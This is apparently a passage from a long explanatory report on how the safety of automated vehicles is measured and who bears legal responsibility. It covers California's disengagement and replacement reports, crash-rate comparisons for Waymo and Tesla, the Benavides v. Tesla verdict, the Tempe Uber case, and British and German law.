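| Year 2, same software | 10,000 | 20 | 90,000 | 9 | 3,448 |
| Year 2, worse software | 10,000 | 25 | 90,000 | 12 | 2,703 |

The rate improves 3.6-fold with the same software. In the last row, the software has got worse on both kinds of road, but the company can still report that its cars go nearly three times as far between disengagements.

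Outsiders could not adjust disengagement rates for the type of road. Under the California Code of Regulations, each disengagement record named the type of road, but companies reported miles only as a monthly total for each car. A reader could count the disengagements on city streets but could not tell how many miles the cars had driven there.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Many takeovers were not needed to prevent harm, so engineers try to work out what would have happened without them. They call this counterfactual simulation, and it usually works roughly like this.

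1. Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's recordings, starting just before the driver took over.
2. They remove the driver's braking or steering and let the ADS software go on controlling a simulated car.
3. They decide how everyone else will move. The simplest choice is to repeat the recorded movements. A more elaborate one is to use models of drivers and pedestrians who react to the simulated car.
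4. They check whether the simulated car hits anything or comes closer than some chosen limit.
5. They may repeat the run with small changes, to see whether the result depends on luck.

The third step is the weakest, because the recording shows how people behaved after the safety driver intervened. Suppose a test car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) when another car, moving at 10 metres per second, cuts in eight metres ahead. The safety driver brakes at once. In the replay nobody intervenes, and the ADS starts braking after two seconds, when the gap is 1.2 metres. Braking at 7 m/s², the test car closes the gap by about another 0.8 metres before it slows to the other car's speed, so the cars do not touch.

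That result assumes the other car holds its speed. If its driver had eased off the accelerator on entering the lane, slowing at just 0.5 m/s², the gap after two seconds would have been 0.2 metres, and the test car would then have hit the other car at a relative speed of about 9 mph. Whether the takeover counts as necessary therefore depends on whether the other driver slows slightly, which is ordinary driving but may not appear in the recording.

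A replay can also miss sensor failures. If engineers give the simulated ADS a complete list of the objects in the scene, it cannot repeat a failure to detect one of them. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors in this way. The result also depends on the limit someone chooses in the fourth step. If only collisions count, a takeover that stopped the car from passing a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare would be classed as unnecessary, and few people would agree with that.

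Simulation is still useful for sorting thousands of takeovers, and a company can learn a lot from running the same scenes on each new version of its software. The results are much harder to use as public evidence, because outsiders don't see the simulation's assumptions or the cases the company discarded.

### Nuro's fall from 2,044 miles to 646

Nuro's last two reports are a good test of how informative the disengagement rate is. In 2024 its cars drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements, or about one every 2,044 miles. In 2025 they drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, or about one every 646 miles. Waymo's and Zoox's rates both improved over the same period.

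Consumer Watchdog sees the fall as evidence that Nuro is not ready to supply the robotaxis Uber plans to run with it. Justin Kloczko, who directs the group's privacy and technology work, called it "frightening" that Uber would deploy them after so little testing and such poor results. The group's statement does not include a reply from Nuro.

At its 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, give or take about 20. It had more than three times that many. The difference is too large to be chance, so something about the cars, routes, drivers or counting must have changed.

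The rate alone does not show why it fell. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved its testing to harder streets to prepare for the robotaxi service. In the invented example above, a change of roads alone shifted the rate by more than Nuro's fell. Nuro may also have told its drivers to be more careful with a new vehicle, or started to report takeovers it used to leave out. A single recurring fault, such as a map error on a street the cars used daily, could also account for a large share of the 244.

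Consumer Watchdog's argument about the small mileage is stronger. It cites the RAND Corporation's estimate that automated vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. But by the same estimate, 157,561 miles were also too few to show that Nuro's cars were dangerous. The fall gave the DMV good reason to ask Nuro what had happened, but it doesn't support anything stronger by itself.

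### Why California ended the reports

The California DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. It wrote that it had dropped disengagement reporting because the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had collectively opposed expanding the reports, arguing that disengagements had less to do with safety than other measures did, because test drivers often switch the system off for discretionary or routine reasons. By December 2025 the DMV was proposing to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and it accepted the companies' argument in full.

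According to the DMV's explanation, the old rule "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The rule itself was narrower, since it covered only failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. The difference matters for several ordinary cases:

| What happens | Old rule as written | Old rule as the DMV described it | New rule on system failures |
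|---|---|---|---|
| The ADS detects a fault and the driver takes over | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| The ADS has no fault but is about to hit something, and the driver takes over | Reportable | Reportable | Unclear |
| The driver takes over as a precaution | Reportable only if safety required it | Reportable | Not reportable without a system failure |
| The driver switches the ADS off to park at the depot | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |

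The DMV may have been describing how companies applied the rule, in which case it could have clarified the definition instead of abolishing the report. Drivers told to take over when in doubt will make many precautionary takeovers, and a company that reports them all is being careful.

It also repeated the industry's claim that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all capture similar situations, in which the ADS stops driving. In 2022 and 2023, people started more than four in five disengagements while the ADS was still driving, so the claim describes only a minority of the old records.

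### The case for keeping them

Consumer Watchdog defended the reports long before Nuro's figures came out. In 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International quoted the group as saying that crash and disengagement reports "give the public a window into the state of self-driving technology". The group wanted the same disclosure once companies put their cars into public service. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have extended crash and disengagement reports to deployed vehicles from July 2025. It never took effect, and deployed vehicles were still exempt when the reports ended.

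Disengagement reports were most useful for companies early in testing, which had not driven far enough for crashes to reveal much. A company testing cars must complete 50,000 test miles before it can move to the next stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). At Nuro's 2025 rate, it would have about 77 disengagements over that distance and quite possibly no serious crash. Someone deciding whether to remove the safety driver would surely want to read the records of those disengagements, even if they did not trust the rate.

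Researchers used the records in much this way. Khan and colleagues studied what had gone wrong and who had noticed it, which does not require a fair comparison between companies. The study that separated faults from design weaknesses relied on the 2021 reports. Both studies had to work with vague descriptions, which the DMV could have improved by asking for the car's speed, its distance from the hazard and its mileage on each type of road.

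Critics are right that the disengagement rate is a misleading measure of safety, but records of individual disengagements are still worth collecting, as defenders argue. A regulator can stop publishing the rate and keep collecting those records.

### What companies report instead

Five kinds of report now replace the annual disengagement report. Companies file crash reports by the federal deadlines. They file the others monthly for vehicles in testing and quarterly for vehicles in commercial deployment.

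| Report | What triggers it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human takes over because a malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably | Testing with a driver; deployed Level 3 vehicles |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away | Driverless testing; deployed Level 4 and 5 vehicles |
| Hard braking | The ADS cuts the speed by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
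| Crash | A crash in California that federal rules require the company to report | Testing and deployment |
| Miles | Distance driven on public roads | Testing and deployment |

Most of the new testing reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day the DMV adopted them, the reporting requirement began on 26 August 2026, so nobody has a full year of data yet.

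Companies must report to the California DMV every system failure that led to a takeover, with the time, the location to within about ten metres and a plain description of the cause. They must do so even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened, so they can't use simulations to leave out awkward cases. However, the company still decides whether there was a system failure.

For each immobilization, the company reports on the form how long the vehicle was stopped, what the company tried before sending someone, and whether the vehicle was blocking an emergency crew or standing on rail tracks. The company also reports whether several of its vehicles were stuck within 50 metres of each other. This is a real improvement because, according to the California State Assembly, the DMV had until now known of such stops only from social media and news reports.

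But the definition would miss much of what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout. At most about 64 of the 1,593 long stops by Waymo cars that day required a person to retrieve the car. A car that waits 20 minutes for advice in front of an ambulance and then leaves under its own control does not clearly count as immobilized. The form is slightly ambiguous on this point, because one of its possible answers is that the vehicle moved on a remote assistant's command.

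The thresholds for reporting hard braking are a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a speed drop of 3 m/s, which is about 7 mph (for example, from 40 mph to 33). At exactly 5 m/s², that drop takes 0.6 seconds. The DMV set the thresholds to exclude harmless braking, and limited reporting to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. Companies must report what the automated driving system identified as the reason for braking. One option is "no recognized object", which should help identify cars that brake for things that aren't there.

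A simple count of hard-braking events is no better as a score than a count of disengagements, because it treats a car that correctly brakes for a child the same as one that brakes for a shadow. The DMV originally wanted companies to explain the cause of each event but dropped this as too laborious. The hard-braking report also leaves out slower city streets and all commercial service, which is where most people encounter robotaxis.

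Companies with any type of permit must send the DMV their federal crash reports, and must keep doing so even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Having both crash and mileage data is a clear improvement for deployed vehicles, which never had to file disengagement reports. But test companies split their miles only by whether the permit requires a driver. Hard braking per mile therefore has the same problem as before, because companies report braking only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more but report miles on all roads. A company could lower its rate by moving its tests to slower streets.

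Public access to this data is also less certain. The DMV used to publish the disengagement reports every year. Under the new rules, companies can mark confidential business information in their submissions, and the redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public-records law.

### A takeover without a malfunction

Suppose a test car starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. All its sensors and computers are working, but the software has misjudged the other car's speed. The safety driver takes over and prevents a crash. Does the company have to report the takeover?

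On the most natural reading, California's new rule probably doesn't cover a takeover prompted by a poor decision that the software made as designed. The rule covers a takeover "in response to" a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction, and software that works as designed has not obviously malfunctioned. The DMV also says that it wants to exclude "conservative safety practices", and a company could easily describe such a takeover that way.

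The definition could also be read to include the lane change. It covers situations in which the ADS's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and a car about to cause a crash is not driving reliably. The permitted causes include construction, weather and the actions of other road users, none of which is a malfunction by itself. One company could therefore report the lane change on the form while another left it out without breaking any clear instruction, and the two would again be counting different things.

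In the study of 2021 reports, hardware or software faults caused only 14% of disengagements. If companies adopt the narrow reading, the new reports may cover only about one in seven of the events that the old ones did. Those are the events an ADS has the best chance of detecting unaided, and most errors that only a supervisor notices would no longer be reported.

The other reports do not fill the gap. Hard-braking reports cover only braking by the ADS, not by the safety driver. Immobilization reports cover only vehicles without a driver, and if the driver prevents a crash, there is no crash to report. The DMV can still ask a company about any incident it hears of, but nobody outside the company is likely to hear of a crash that a test driver prevented. The DMV could close most of this gap with one sentence stating that a takeover to avoid an imminent collision or traffic violation is reportable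 whether or not anything malfunctioned.

### Counting crashes

Companies have much less discretion over what counts as a crash than over what counts as a disengagement. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required them to report crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was in use at the time or shortly before. They must report ADS crashes that cause even minor property damage. For Level 2, the order mainly covers crashes with serious outcomes, such as a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The federal data may therefore include a robotaxi scraping a parked car, but not a privately owned Tesla doing the same while using FSD.

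The order does not collect mileage, so its crash totals mostly reflect how much each company drives. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless service in the state.

The number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). NHTSA revised its reporting rules in June 2025, so the yearly counts are not strictly comparable.

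Many of these crashes are weak evidence of how the ADS drives. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes in the county caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was stationary in 82 of the 186. Usually someone had driven into it, although a car that stops in a bad place may be partly at fault. The Los Angeles Times also describes three fatal crashes, in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona, that involved a Waymo that did not appear to be at fault.

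### Waymo against human drivers

To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers need to know how often people have the same kind of crash per mile on similar roads. Minor crashes are a poor basis for comparison because drivers often don't report them, whereas robotaxi companies must. Crashes that cause serious injuries are a more reliable basis, but they are so rare that only a very large fleet has enough of them to compare.

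In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's driverless cars with human drivers. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, they found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The margin of error is wide because there were few such crashes, and Waymo has a clear interest in the result. But the study uses crashes that the company had to report to a regulator, which makes it much stronger evidence than any disengagement rate.

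A result like this applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that current robotaxi data reflect limited operating conditions. Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025, after the period Kusano and colleagues studied. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, after three entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police units that were slowing traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

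If so, they did not raise Waymo's crash rate. They also would not have been recorded as hard braking, which commercial service does not have to report, or as immobilizations unless a car got stuck. The cars endangered road workers but happened not to hit them, and the DMV acted on individual incidents rather than waiting for a statistic.

### Tesla's figures for FSD

Tesla reports that cars using FSD (Supervised) travel much farther between collisions than US drivers do on average. Critics object that the two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the software. Owners choose when to switch FSD on, many of the miles driven with it are on motorways, and their cars are newer than average. A count that relies on the deployment of airbags and similar devices also misses most of the crashes that police record, as NHTSA found with Autopilot.

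Better matching could remove many of these problems, but the Waymo and Tesla crash rates would still measure different things. Waymo's driverless rate measures what happens when the ADS drives and nobody in the car corrects it, while Tesla's rate for FSD measures the software together with the driver who supervises it.

Suppose a driverless car makes one dangerous error every million miles and crashes each time. A supervised car makes one every 5,000 miles, but its driver catches 99.5% of them. Both cars crash once every million miles. Without its driver, the supervised car would crash 200 times as often.

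The combined rate is the right one for an owner who wants to know whether driving with FSD is safer than driving without it, provided the comparison is fair and the owner pays as much attention as the drivers in the data. It cannot show whether the car is ready to drive empty. To show that, Tesla would have to publish how often drivers take over and estimate what would have happened if they had not. Doing so would involve the same difficulties that made California's disengagement reports hard to interpret.

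## Who is responsible in law when something goes wrong

Tesla's crash rate for FSD (Supervised) combines the software's mistakes with the driver's, but after a serious crash somebody usually has to separate them. One crash can produce three different answers, because police and prosecutors want to know who broke the traffic law, the injured want to know who will pay, and regulators want to know whether the company should keep selling or running its cars.

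The SAE levels don't settle any of this, because they describe designs and impose no duties. In the United States, state law covers traffic offences and most claims for damages, while NHTSA deals with defects in vehicles. The usual American answers are these:

| | Level 2 car | Level 4 test car with a safety driver | Driverless Level 4 car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commits the traffic offence? | The driver | Usually the safety driver | Nobody in the car; some states name the company |
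| Who pays for the harm? | The driver or their insurer, sometimes with the maker | Usually the company, as employer and developer | Usually the company or its insurer |
| Who answers to the regulator? | The maker, for defects and advertising | The company that holds the test permit | The company that holds the permit |

### Why a Level 2 driver is normally liable

Traffic law applies to whoever is driving, which at Level 2 is the person in the driver's seat. That person must still stop at red lights when a driver-assistance system is on, just as a driver using cruise control must still obey the speed limit. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people. Its driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023.

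The driver normally pays as well, because looking at a phone is negligent whatever the software is doing. The maker shares the fault if the injured person can show that a defect in the car, or a missing warning, contributed to the crash. Florida courts use two tests for a defect, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains:

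- Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended, or in a way the maker could foresee.
- Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.

Courts judge a car's design by what engineers knew when the maker built it. A 2019 car is not defective just because cars sold in 2026 monitor their drivers better. Even when the driver was careless, the maker can be liable if that kind of carelessness was foreseeable and the design made it more likely or more dangerous.

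### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

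McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and their case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, says the trial depended on whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's public statements justified punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Judge Beth Bloom had already dismissed a claim that this particular car was badly made. She let the most important defect theories go to the jury in a 70-page opinion, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

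The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three things:

1. a geographic limit that would have kept Autopilot from working on that road;
2. a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
3. automatic braking for hazards outside the car's own lane.

The car had detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame and that no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash.

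In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports total compensatory damages of about $129 million, of which Tesla owes only its share.

| Part of the award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
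| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

Before the trial the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025).

It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and that most states award nothing to someone who bears most of the fault for their own injury. Suppose a crash causes $10 million of harm and a jury divides the fault as in Miami. A bystander could collect $3.3 million from the maker, but an injured driver would collect nothing in most states. California would still allow the driver to collect $3.3 million.

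The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, says no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will also brake for things that aren't there. Its point about braking is fair, but its claim that consumers could not have expected the camera or the geographic limit is less convincing, because General Motors had sold Super Cruise with both since 2017. The plaintiffs still had to show that either would have changed what McGee did. A camera alert might have come too late, but if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might not have reached for the phone.

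### The appeal and the size of the award

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the award stands for now but isn't final.

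Tesla could pay much less even if its share of the fault stays the same. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages, meaning Tesla's own share. That cap would be $128 million and would reduce the total to about $170 million. A cap of three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded, so it would not reduce what Tesla owes.

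Much of the argument outside the courtroom is about innovation. The three groups cited here all have members with money at stake. The Chamber warns that makers will leave out useful safety features if including one exposes them to claims that they should have included more. A trade association of manufacturers says the verdict punishes car makers for their customers' recklessness, according to Kang (2026) in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

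The Chamber's warning about the defect claims seems overstated. A company worried by this verdict could keep automated steering and add a better check on the driver, which is much cheaper than abandoning the feature. The Chamber's complaint about unpredictability is stronger, since $200 million is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. However, the jury heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

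### Verdicts before Miami, settlements after it

Tesla had won at trial before. In 2023 a California jury awarded no damages to Justine Hsu, who had sued over a crash in her Model S. Jurors blamed distraction and thought Tesla had made clear that the car did not drive itself, according to the Australian motoring site CarExpert. That October, Tesla won the first US Autopilot trial over a fatal crash (Reuters, *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash*, 2023). The driver in that case had been drinking.

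Since the Miami case, Tesla has mostly kept crash lawsuits away from juries. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports at least four more Autopilot settlements by February 2026. By July, Tesla had also settled a suit over the fatal 2023 crash involving FSD that led NHTSA to open a defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

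In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit that might have led to the most revealing trial so far. In February 2023 a 2014 Tesla Model S on Autopilot, travelling at about 70 mph, had hit a fire engine parked across a Californian freeway. The crash killed the car's driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. The family claimed that Tesla's marketing had led him to trust the system too much. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let their fraud claims proceed, finding the name "Autopilot" itself "plausibly misleading" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). He also allowed claims based on Elon Musk's statement that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver.

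Tesla won a fatal case before a jury in October 2023, which Lambert overlooks in writing that the company lost badly the one time it let such a case reach a jury. Tesla may still have had good reason to settle, because California law would have let the dead man's family recover some damages even if he was mostly at fault, and his brother had only been a passenger. But other courts can't learn from a confidential settlement, so a single verdict, still under appeal, remains the best guide to when the maker of a Level 2 system must pay damages.

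### California's case against the names

A regulator can act against misleading advertising without proving that it caused a crash. California's DMV, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the DMV announced that an administrative judge had agreed and had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV gave the company time to change its marketing before any suspension.

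Tesla avoided the suspension, according to a headline linked by Mishra (2026) in *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*. *Tesla får miljardböter för dödsolycka under självkörning*, in the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se, reports that on the DMV's orders the company reluctantly dropped the name "Autopilot" in California and added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". Nobody paid compensation, so owners who had bought their cars under the old names got nothing from the case. The case did change what later buyers read, which a damages award years after a crash can't do.

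### The safety driver in Tempe

A safety driver's legal position is similar to that of a Level 2 driver, except that she works for the company whose software she supervises. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, each of the three questions had a different answer.

Prosecutors charged only the safety driver over the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Arizona. In March 2019, the Yavapai County prosecutor handling the case said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing.

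Uber's weak oversight, which the NTSB found had contributed to the crash, could easily support a civil claim. A criminal charge would be much harder to prove, because a prosecutor normally has to show that particular people at the company were culpably negligent, and the decisions behind the crash probably came from several teams.

Companies sometimes face criminal charges over automated driving, but for what they tell the authorities rather than for how their cars drive. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the pedestrian its car had dragged in San Francisco. It paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution for the false report.

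### A notice in place of a ticket

When no one is in the driver's seat, a police officer has no driver to ticket. Texas treats the owner of an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law. California has created a new document for such cases, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance.

1. An officer who sees an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law writes down the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate, and confirms that the ADS was engaged.
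2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers.
3. The manufacturer passes it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it for priority because the car's driving seemed dangerous.
4. The DMV may ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking, steering and distance from other road users.

Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, according to the law firms Sidley (*California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*) and Covington (in a client alert). The California State Assembly gives the date as 1 January, which appears to be a mistake.

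The California DMV says the change lets police "cite AV companies for moving violations", but the notice they issue carries no set fine. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence, but the Assembly's staff found it unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do about a notice. They also found that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV learns of a violation from the company that committed it. Requiring the officer to send a copy would fix this at almost no cost.

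There is no fine, but a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company with 3,000 robotaxis. The DMV can now take stronger action by limiting a fleet's size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, or by revoking the permit. In November it barred Waymo from California's freeways under its power to act against an imminent hazard. Repeated notices could give the DMV grounds for a milder restriction, if it receives them all.

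Claims for damages are simpler. To get a permit in California, a company must show that it could pay a court judgment, through insurance, its own funds or a bond. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi isn't driving, so they can't be negligent as a driver. The injured person can sue the company without first finding out which engineer or employee was at fault.

### Britain: immunity for the person in the seat

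Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. This definition is close to the test for supervision used earlier. A car that relies on its driver to monitor it therefore can't qualify, however well it drives, and the driver remains fully responsible.

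For a car that does qualify, the Act separates two arrangements:

- If someone is in a position to take the controls, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, they commit no offence through the way the car drives. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the car asks them to take over, the immunity lasts through a set period for doing so and then ends, whether or not they have responded.
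- If the car needs no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

In both arrangements, an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the developer, is legally responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can order it to correct a fault, fine it or withdraw its authorisation. Giving them false safety information or withholding safety information from them is a crime. An Act of 2018 requires the car's insurer to compensate anyone injured first, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself, which would cover much of California's complaint about "Autopilot".

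Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government set full implementation for the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026. On that timetable, no private driver in Britain can claim the immunity yet.

### Germany: a supervisor who is not a driver

Since July 2021, German law has allowed driverless Level 4 vehicles to operate in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor is not the driver and does not have to watch continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition, suggest possible manoeuvres and wait for the supervisor's decision. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it, and not carry it out if it would endanger people.

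In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must pay for harm even if no one proves fault. The limit for deaths and injuries is €10 million, twice that for an ordinary car. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. The user of a Level 3 car may look away from the road but still counts as the driver, and so has less legal protection than in Britain.

Germany has a separate ordinance for remote driving, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period. It allows remote driving in approved areas and treats the person driving remotely as the driver, with a driver's duties. German law, like the industry, thus distinguishes between advising a vehicle and controlling it, and it makes the person who controls the vehicle personally responsible. California also defines the two roles separately and requires a dedicated permit only for remote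 driving.

### What Congress has not decided

No federal statute in the United States defines who is the driver of an automated vehicle. When Sidley reviewed California's new rules in spring 2026, the SELF-DRIVE Act was before Congress, and its prospects were uncertain. The bill would stop states from restricting the introduction of an ADS whose manufacturer has prepared a safety case. Sidley expected hard questions about how much authority the states would keep. California's requirement of 50,000 test miles at each stage, which no other state has, would be an obvious target for federal preemption.

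State legislatures could also change who pays. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### One wrong answer under four sets of rules

Suppose a driverless car reaches roadworks where a temporary traffic light shows red. The ADS cannot determine whether the light is working, so it sends a query to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the image for three seconds and wrongly replies that the light is broken. The car then drives into the single open lane and injures a motorcyclist coming the other way.

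| | Who answers for the red light? | Who pays the motorcyclist? |
|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer receives a notice, if an officer saw the violation | The company, after a claim for negligence or a defect |
| Texas | The owner of the ADS, as operator | The company, on similar grounds |
| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | The authorised entity and the licensed operator, through regulatory penalties | The insurer, which can then recover from whoever was at fault |
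| Germany | The keeper and the technical supervisor, each for their own duties | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault |

None of these legal systems clearly treats the remote assistant as the driver, because the ADS kept control of the steering and brakes. If the assistant had driven the car remotely through the light, German law would certainly treat them as the driver, and a California prosecutor would have a much stronger case against them.

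The motorcyclist would be compensated fastest in Germany or Britain. In California, lawyers could argue that the assistant was careless, that the ADS should not have acted on a single unconfirmed answer, or both. The distinction hardly matters when one company employs the assistant and builds the software. It matters more when the fleet, the software and the call centre belong to different companies, as they may when Uber runs robotaxis with Nuro's system, because each company could blame the others. The British Act has a milder version of this problem. It makes the operator responsible for overseeing the trip and the authorised entity responsible for how the car drives, and this mistake was partly a failure of oversight and partly a failure of driving.

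German law requires the car to refuse dangerous manoeuvres, but that would have helped only if the car had detected the motorcyclist in time. It would not have helped in Austin, where passing the school bus was illegal but the lane was clear.

The least settled question is whether a remote assistant could face a criminal charge, and no court appears to have ruled on it. In many places, negligence that causes death or injury is a crime even if the person was not driving, and the Tempe case shows that prosecutors may find an individual easier to charge than a company. If the assistant works in the Philippines, bringing them before an American court would be difficult.

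### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, is the best-known account of how blame falls on the human operators of automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly protect the system's reputation by taking the moral and legal blame, despite having had little control over what the system did. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly from an autopilot.

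The Tempe case partly fits her description. Uber decided how many people would sit in the car and when the software would sound an alert, but the only person criminally charged was an employee who had decided neither. Still, "little control" understates the safety driver's control in this case, since an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death or at least braked earlier. McGee also had some control, because he could have chosen not to reach for his phone on the floor.

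The reply to Elish is that someone must have a reason to pay attention. If Level 2 drivers could always pass the blame to the manufacturer, some would watch the road less than they do now, putting bystanders at greater risk. A safety driver who knew that only her employer could be held responsible might also pay less attention.

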